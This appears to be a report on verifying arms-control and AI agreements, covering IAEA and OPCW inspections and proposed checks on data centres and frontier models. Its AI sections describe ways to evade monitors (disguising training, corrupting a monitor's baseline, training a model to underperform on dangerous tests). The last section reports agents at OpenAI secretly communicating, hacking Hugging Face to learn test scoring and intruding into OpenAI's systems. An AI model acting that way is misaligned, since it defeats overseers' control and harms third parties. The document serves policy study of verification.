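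When a country's own inspectors report a violation, its rival can dismiss the finding as politically motivated, and there is no neutral body to settle even an honest disagreement. From 2018 Russia argued it could not confirm that the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States replied that it had followed New START. The treaty's joint commission worked by consensus, so it could not rule against either side. The two countries also accused each other of breaking the INF Treaty, and other governments had to decide which of them to believe.

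Access for inspectors also depends on the relationship between the two countries, which inspections are supposed to make safer. The United States could no longer inspect Russian bases during the war in Ukraine, when misjudging Russia's nuclear forces would have been especially dangerous. A treaty that forbids suspending inspections still cannot force a country to admit inspectors. Evidence from earlier visits gradually goes out of date as missiles move and new ones enter service.

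Finally, countries outside the arrangement gain no access of their own. Under the INF Treaty, Western European countries had to admit Soviet inspectors to American missile bases on their territory, but they had no right to send inspectors to the Soviet Union. Many Soviet missiles could reach those countries but not most of the United States. Yet the Western European governments had to rely on what Washington chose to tell them about the inspections.

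## Inspection by an international body: nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons

A country that could never negotiate the right to inspect a rival can still get findings from inspectors who work for all parties to a treaty. The IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether its 193 members are complying with the ban on chemical weapons.

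### How the IAEA checks a country's figures

Almost every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. The other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA "safeguards" on all their nuclear material. NTI's *Treaty Verification* describes safeguards as technical measures for checking independently that nobody is misusing nuclear plants or material.

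The checks start with bookkeeping. Each plant has to count and measure its nuclear material and submit an itemised list. The list gives the type, quantity, form and location of the material and any changes since the last list, as Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). The IAEA then works out whether the figures add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

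If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If it finds only 547 kg, the missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, stolen, or the result of a measurement error. In large plants that process powders and liquids, ordinary measurement errors can hide a dangerous amount. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year and could measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten times that amount.

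The IAEA therefore checks the accounts against the material itself. Its inspectors count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they depend on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it can't prevent it. As long as the seal is intact, inspectors usually don't need to measure the contents again. They call the unbroken record from cameras and seals "continuity of knowledge".

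The IAEA also compares a country's reports and inspectors' findings with other information, including satellite images and tips from other governments. Krawec describes an internal database that collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts check the entries by hand and use them in a roughly yearly review of each country. A country that cheats therefore has to keep its accounts, its buildings and the public information about its activities consistent with one another.

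In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

### How many items inspectors have to check

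Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything on a list, so they check a random sample. Suppose a country declares *N* items and has falsified *r* of them, and the inspectors check *n*. Any one false item has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*r*</sup>. If the inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing every false item, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for *n*:

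*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*r*</sup>)

Suppose a country declares 1,000 server racks in its data centres and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing every falsely declared rack (β = 0.1).

| False racks among the 1,000 | Racks the inspectors have to check |
|---|---|
| 20 | 109 |
| 5 | 369 |
| 1 | 900 |

As under New START, small samples are much better at exposing large-scale cheating than small violations, so inspectors need to decide how much cheating would matter. For nuclear material, the IAEA can start from the amount needed for a bomb, about 8 kg of plutonium. If a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg in each, a country could get that much by emptying four cans, so inspectors would have to check about 219. If each can held only 0.1 kg, the country would have to empty 80, and inspectors would need to check only about 14. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent amount for computing power.

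The rule assumes that inspectors always recognise a false item when they check it. If they recognised a false rack only 80% of the time, 109 checks would leave a 16% chance of missing all 20 false racks, instead of 10%. The rule also assumes that the host cannot predict which items the inspectors will pick, or swap those items afterwards.

Sampling declared racks cannot reveal undeclared sites. A country could pass a check of all 1,000 declared racks while running 10,000 more in an undeclared building.

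### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, IAEA safeguards in practice covered only the places where a country had declared nuclear material, and Iraq exploited this gap. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraq had thousands of people working on a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not search.

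The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors go anywhere. That June, inspectors pursued trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September another team found documents about the weapons programme in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days. Iraq had also planned to take fuel from its inspected reactors between visits and make a bomb from it, but the war interrupted the work.

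The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it has to report on much more than nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces and look for microscopic particles, a technique that is hard to defeat. In 2003 inspectors found traces of enriched uranium in a workshop in Tehran even though Iran had renovated the building before it let them take samples.

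The protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA's conclusions depend on whether a country has adopted it. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards had the protocol in force in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137. For 61 others with the protocol and 31 countries without it, the agency could conclude only that the declared material was in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion for 15 countries that still had an outdated agreement designed for states with little or no nuclear material.

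The number of countries with the broader conclusion was still 75 in 2025, with evaluations continuing in 63 more, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). An unfinished evaluation does not mean the IAEA suspects a country, since ruling out secret work takes much longer than checking a list. A country's cooperation may also not be enough. For example, the IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its material.

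The five recognised nuclear powers face much weaker checks. They offer some of their civilian facilities for inspection, and the IAEA reports only on those it selects. The United States and China have therefore never accepted the full system they expect of other countries. An AI treaty that let international inspectors check all their frontier developers would require more of them than nuclear safeguards do.

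### Iran after the bombing

Even when the IAEA has a right to inspect, it needs the host country to let its inspectors in. It first learned about some of Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed them, according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspections, sanctions and negotiations followed. In 2015 Iran agreed to extensive monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying.

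Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspectors also lost access to its workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA therefore can't say how many centrifuges Iran has now, according to its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The board said that since 2019 Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

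In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran still let inspectors into sites that the attacks had not damaged, as the IAEA (2026) told its board in March. But the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have returned only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

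The greatest concern is Iran's most highly enriched uranium. When the first attacks began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months.

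Satellite images have been a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

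Iran might have had to declare that plant earlier if it had not stopped following the IAEA's current rule in 2021. That rule requires a country to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, while the older rule normally requires it only 180 days before the facility receives nuclear material. The difference can give a country several more years to keep a site secret.

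The IAEA says it can't verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its board repeated this in a resolution of 10 June, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which passed by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions. The IAEA has not said that Iran is building a bomb. Neither the IAEA nor its board can force Iran to open a site, but the board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

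Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They argued that inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle.

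Iran has reason to fear that inspectors who found its uranium would reveal the location to the world, since two countries have already bombed such sites. But Iran could give the same reason if it were secretly building a weapon, so its refusal is hard to interpret. Other governments considering inspections will have noticed that admitting inspectors for years did not protect Iran from attack. They may also have noticed that Iran had withheld cooperation on important questions long before the attack.

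Losing access also causes problems after inspectors return. If Iran readmitted them, they could not rely on their old records, because the seals and cameras can no longer show what has happened to the material since. They would have to find and measure it again, and some of it may be under rubble. If they found 400 kg instead of 440.9 kg, they might need years to work out what had happened to the rest, and they might never succeed.

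### Routine inspections of the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave the OPCW two main tasks. The first was to watch countries destroy their chemical weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023. The second task, which has no end date, is to check that the ordinary chemical industry is not making new weapons.

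This is difficult because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. The convention sorts the most relevant ones into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons and close precursors with few peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| 2 | Chemicals with some industrial uses that could help make weapons | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas |
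| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, a First World War weapon now used in making plastics |

A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and only for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. Each year, governments also declare factories that handle more than set amounts of the other listed chemicals, and many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

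The OPCW then chooses plants to inspect. It gives a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and can inspect it for up to 96 hours. It gives Schedule 3 plants and those making unlisted chemicals five days' notice, and normally has 24 hours on site. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. With around 5,000 plants open to inspection, the average plant would be visited about once in 20 years, although the riskiest plants are visited more often. A factory manager who wanted to cheat might accept those odds, but a government that wanted a large stock of weapons would probably need several plants, and each additional plant raises the chance that inspectors visit at least one. Because these visits are routine, they don't imply suspicion, which makes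 them easier for governments and companies to accept.

### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, and governments worried that they would learn military secrets. The convention deals with this through managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive things from inspectors. The host can cover equipment, put away documents, switch off computer screens and limit chemical tests to checking whether relevant substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it restricts access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not breaking the ban.

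Suppose inspectors want to know whether a factory has made a nerve agent in a particular reactor, and the company says the room contains a secret production process. The company could cover the control panels and let one inspector in to look at the reactor. Or it could bring out a sample for the inspectors to analyse. The OPCW can set its software to compare the results only with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention, so the inspectors need not learn what else is in the sample.

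This works well when the inspectors' question is narrow. They can test for a nerve agent without understanding the company's process, just as American inspectors could count Russian warheads without seeing their design. It works less well if the inspectors don't know what they are looking for, because they can't tell whether the host has covered a trade secret or the evidence. The host also chooses much of the alternative evidence. Inspectors can report that it was not good enough, but this gives other governments a reason for suspicion without establishing whether the host complied.

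The Additional Protocol also provides for managed access at nuclear sites, so the practice isn't limited to chemical weapons inspections. In both cases, though, inspectors benefit from being able to test for physical traces that are hard to remove.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one party requests because it suspects another of a breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one at any place, declared or not, in the territory of another member, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. A single ally of the accused country therefore can't block the inspection, whereas it could in a body that worked by consensus.

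The host country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after they enter the country, though they can watch vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The host could destroy documents in that time, but removing every trace of a nerve agent would be harder.

No country has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. One reason is the risk to the accuser, which has to name a place and may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, either because the accuser was wrong or because the host moved the evidence, the accused country can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. It may also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own defence laboratories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments tend not to use such rights against countries that have a great power as a patron. After almost 30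 years without a request, the first one would also be a dramatic accusation, which gives governments even more reason to try something milder.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW soon doubted that the declaration was complete, and in 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people. No government requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW relied instead on a special fact-finding mission and on a joint investigation with the UN. The joint investigation blamed the Syrian government, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal.

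The OPCW's members then voted by majority to create their own team to identify the attackers, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. They could do this because Russia has no veto in the OPCW. But Syria did not make a full declaration. The OPCW began to get better access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and its successors promised to cooperate.

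The right to request an inspection might deter cheating even if it is never used, but how well it does so depends on both how likely a request is and how likely inspectors are to detect a violation. If the chance of a request is 2% and inspectors would detect a violation 70% of the time, the chance of exposure is 1.4%. Better inspectors could raise this to 2% at most, while making a request ten times as likely would raise it to 14%.

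### Staff and money

Both organisations are small compared with the industries they inspect.

| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 870, including about 275 inspectors who regularly travel | Roughly 500, with about 100 in the field |
| Yearly budget | €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026 | Roughly €80 million for the whole organisation |
| Inspections | Nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 | 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic |

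The safeguards staff figures come from the IAEA, and the number of OPCW field staff comes from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The inspection counts are not directly comparable because the OPCW's total leaves out its visits to weapons stocks and its work in Syria.

Safeguards take up about two-fifths of the IAEA's regular budget of €442.1 million, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The safeguards budget works out at about €57,000 per field verification. Most of this pays for things other than travel, including analysts, laboratories, cameras and the people who review the accounts.

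International inspectorates depend on money from their member states. For 2026 and 2027, member states froze the IAEA's budget in cash terms, leaving it 3.8% a year below what the IAEA had requested to keep up with prices, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards was rising. Some members also pay late or not at all. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid contributions for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed. A few large contributors could weaken inspections everywhere by withholding their money, without openly opposing any inspection.

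The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits most staff to seven years. The limit keeps any one group of officials from becoming entrenched, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already causes a brain drain.

### Who inspects in 99 treaty provisions

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compares these arrangements with other arms control agreements, using a dataset from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The dataset contains 99 provisions for checking compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. The paper divides the provisions by who carries out the inspections.

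| | The parties' own inspectors | An institution's inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral agreements | 20 | 18 | 38 |

Institutions do the inspecting in 47% of the multilateral provisions but only 5% of the bilateral ones. Of the 18 multilateral provisions that use an institution, about ten use a body that the treaty created, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The rest use an existing body, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the IAEA.

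Part of the explanation is that the number of inspection arrangements grows quickly with membership. Two countries need only two inspection teams, but if each of the OPCW's 193 members inspected all the others, they would need 193 × 192 = 37,056 separate arrangements, and most members could not afford their share. Even so, just over half of the multilateral provisions include the parties' own inspectors, so a treaty with many members, such as the Antarctic Treaty, does not have to create an inspectorate.

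Institutions also have a larger role when one party suspects another. They carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the dataset (69%), but appear in 21% of all the provisions. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors concentrate on particular items, such as a missile. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analysed the same dataset, report that institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors.

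These figures count what governments wrote into treaties, so they can't show which kind of inspection works better. The nine challenge verifications are rights to inspect, counted whether or not inspectors have ever used them. Provisions from the same treaty tend to resemble each other, so 99 provisions are much weaker evidence than 99 separate treaties would be. A few treaties could account for most of the challenge provisions.

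The two write-ups also give different treaty counts. Chennery and colleagues count 31 and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, though both report the same 99 provisions. The difference is too small to change the general pattern, but it is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

### Whether governments believe international inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Iran can dismiss an American accusation as coming from an enemy, but it is harder to dismiss an agency whose safeguards staff come from nearly 100 countries and whose findings 21 governments voted to support. The agency also gives countries without spy satellites information that doesn't depend on what the United States or Russia chooses to tell them.

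Inspectors' neutrality is easily compromised, however. In the 1990s, American intelligence officers used the UN inspections in Iraq as cover for spying on the Iraqi government, as US officials acknowledged in 1999. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the admission made it harder to dismiss similar complaints by other countries. An international body has to recruit many of its experts from the few countries with the relevant knowledge, which also have the largest intelligence services.

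A correct finding may also change nothing if a powerful government doesn't want to accept it. International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American experts then spent more than a year searching the country with full access, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

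## Inspecting AI developers and data centres

To check that country B is keeping its agreement with country A to test frontier models before deploying them widely, A's inspectors would need to know what B's computers had done. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of uranium by wiping a wall, but a computer that has trained a secret model may look just like one that has been answering customers' questions.

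No country has carried out such an inspection, but researchers have described how one might work. The sequence below draws mainly on Baker and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) propose many of the same steps.

| Step | Possible now | Needs research | What physical access can replace |
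|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and chips | Lists, visits and counting | Chips that prove where they are | Location-reporting chips, if inspectors count chips and install cameras |
| Confirm and seal the hardware | Seals, cameras and spot checks | Enclosures that resist a state's experts | Some of the enclosures, if inspectors stay on site |
| Compare work records with power and network data | Basic meters and logs | Methods that work on whole data centres and against disguise | Some monitoring, if inspectors restrict the cables between chips |
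| Recompute samples | Reruns on the developer's own chips | A computer that both sides trust | The shared computer, if inspectors can watch reruns and read the code |
| Test the model | Tests with the developer's help | Better tests, and chips that keep secrets from states | Some chip security, if both sides guard the room |
| Confirm that the deployed model is the tested one | Comparing files on chosen servers | Continuous checks on every copy | Remote checks, if inspectors can visit servers without warning |

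### Counting the chips and sealing them

B first declares where its AI data centres are and how many chips of each type they hold. A's inspectors then count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start this immediately if B let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could do some of the work by video, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes as a relatively established way to check where chips are.

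The main obstacle to declarations is a lack of authority, not of technology. Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible versions for AI and rated the feasibility of a compulsory hardware inventory as low, because no international body has the power to demand one. Voluntary reporting by developers got a medium rating. A public database of news, company announcements and shipping information got a high rating, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The database might help A notice a data centre missing from B's list, but it would not show what happens inside.

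Scher and Thiergart would look for undeclared sites mainly by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and several small data centres can work together to train one model. Suppose manufacturers have supplied B with 500,000 chips. B declares 470,000 and proves that it has scrapped 20,000. The missing 10,000 are only 2% of the total, but they could be enough to train a frontier model. A therefore needs very accurate sales records and has to watch for smuggling. If B makes its own chips, A would also have to monitor the factories, much as American inspectors watched the gate at Votkinsk.

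Chips might eventually report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 km from the server. But each chip would have to identify itself with a secret digital key. If B extracted the key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place.

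After the count, inspectors have to make sure that nobody alters the hardware. They can seal server cabinets, as the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material. Checking the chips is much harder. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading chip, except perhaps by destroying it. They therefore prefer to put simpler monitoring devices around the chips, which both sides could inspect or make together using older manufacturing technology.

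Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce these devices in as little as several months, while a new feature inside AI chips would take years to spread. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case, in less than two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still lists tamper-proof cases among the proposed solutions.

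### Finding out what the chips did

B then gives A a log of the jobs its chips have run. A can check part of the log by measuring the chips' electricity use. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm in a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs over a day. In small-scale training, an operator using disguise also needed about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to get an equally good model. The method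 has not yet been tested in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current in a single real chip running a very small model. A monitor learned the electrical pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so A would need to combine readings from many chips before acting on them.

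B could also attack the monitor by secretly training a model while A recorded the permitted work. The monitor then treated training as normal and raised no alarm. A could test the monitor on known training work, but Kimpson found that this did not expose every such attack. A's inspectors would do better to supervise the recording themselves.

Network traffic provides separate evidence. Devices on the cables could make digital fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, and A could compare these fingerprints with B's log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* aims to remove one of the harder requirements, a processor that both sides trust.

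Inspectors with physical access could use a cruder method, letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to B's code. But it is aimed at the first large training run, and they acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover later training and the use of finished models.

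If the available checks aren't good enough, B could switch the chips off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include this in a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, alongside continuous verification of how chips are used. Verifying that a chip has no power is much easier than verifying what it is calculating. But the A-and-B rule is meant to let B keep developing and selling AI, so B would accept a shutdown only for chips it could spare.

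### Rerunning part of the work

Meters may show that B was training a model, but not which one. To find out, A would require B to prove some entries in its log. While a job runs, B's computers would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the data and code. The strings reveal nothing useful about the data and code, but any later change to either would produce a different string. A would receive the strings immediately and later choose a few stretches of work at random. B would then supply the original data to a computer that both sides trust, which would check the strings, repeat the calculation and report whether the result matched.

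A also has to check that the verified jobs leave too little computing capacity for a secret one. Suppose B has 20,000 chips, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If A verifies how 95% of them were used, about 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A forbidden project that needed 5,000 chips for 60 days would use 7.2 million, so it could not have fitted. But if better algorithms cut the requirement to a quarter, it would need only 1.8 million and would fit. A would therefore have to verify a larger share of the work as algorithms improved.

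To rerun a 1% sample of B's work over the same 90 days, the trusted computer would need only about 200 chips. But both countries would have to trust it with B's most valuable secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also list unsolved technical problems, such as detecting code and data that B has designed to pass the check while concealing other work.

The trusted computer would also have to distinguish cheating from small natural differences, because AI calculations don't always give exactly the same result twice. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to do this for a model's answers. Until a trusted computer exists, A's experts could watch B rerun the work on B's own machines, but they would probably need to read B's code to know what B was running.

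### Testing the model in a shared room

A will also want to run its own tests, because B's may have missed something. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two sides would build, maintain and guard together. B would bring the model and A the test questions, without either seeing what the other brought. Only the agreed results would leave the building.

Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets them run code both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. Physical precautions could partly make up for this weakness. The building could have no outside connection and guards from both countries, and the two sides could destroy the storage devices together after each test.

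B would still be letting secret code run on its model. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides should be able to inspect the software that runs the tests, while the questions stay secret. B could also insist that A receive only one score per test, so that A could not smuggle the model out in the scores. Fifty scores from 0 to 100 contain about 330 bits of information, whereas the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up trillions of bits.

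This arrangement would protect the tests but not improve them. AI institutes have got different results from the same model even when they were cooperating, and B could deliberately train its model to do badly on dangerous questions. To counter that, A would need experts who could examine the model's training, or time to try many ways of drawing out its abilities.

### Checking the model that people use

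Once A has tested a model, it can calculate a fingerprint of the weights and check it against the weights on B's servers. Inspectors could do this on randomly chosen servers during a visit, but B could switch models after they left. A would need to leave devices in the data centre to prevent that.

A could also examine the answers the public receives. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, which found that the answers from 11 did not statistically match those from the original weights. Companies can save money by substituting a cheaper version, so a mismatch doesn't prove anyone meant to evade a safety rule. But the study shows that outsiders can detect substitution when they have the original model for comparison.

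If the model were secret, A would not have the original, but the shared data centre could keep a copy and make the comparison. B might still use the approved model only for requests that looked like checks. *DiFR* warns of a similar trick, in which a provider uses the right model only at the setting that is easiest to verify.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another approach, in which the provider records intermediate results for each answer and the customer has a secure processor recompute a part of the calculation that the customer chooses. If the provider had swapped the model, the results would not match. A could adapt this method to inspect servers it knew about, but could not use it to detect a secret copy that B's army ran in an undeclared data centre.

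### How soon inspections could be ready

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers would be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to regulate. On these assumptions, they concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were much less optimistic about AI weapons, judging that verification would be "very limited" today and "limited" after the same effort.

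Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large projects. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own:

- security features in AI chips
- devices that intercept data between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully.

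Several layers would help most if they failed for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5%. But if B could defeat both the power meters and the network devices by bribing the same technician, using both would add very little over using one.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by Chinese and Western researchers, groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Interviews and visits fit the first group, cryptographic commitments the second, and sealed chips and meters the third. The three are meant to complement one another. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and they discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. Such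 research matters because each country would have little reason to rely on a device that only the other's engineers had examined.

The studies' broad agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because their authorship overlaps. Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage is an author of both that report and the study by Baker and colleagues. The studies also assess designs mostly on paper. Governments would learn more from a trial in which one team hid a training run in a working data centre and another tried to find it than from another survey of the options.

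### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to an AI inspection so far took place in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, let them question staff and collected data at their request.

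In that time, they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test was scored, not to steal the answers. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing the public version of a model. OpenAI itself did not know during the attack that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

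But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They had seven questions to answer and focused on events between 7 and 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, the company's planned remedies, and whether OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in a way that encouraged this behaviour. The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

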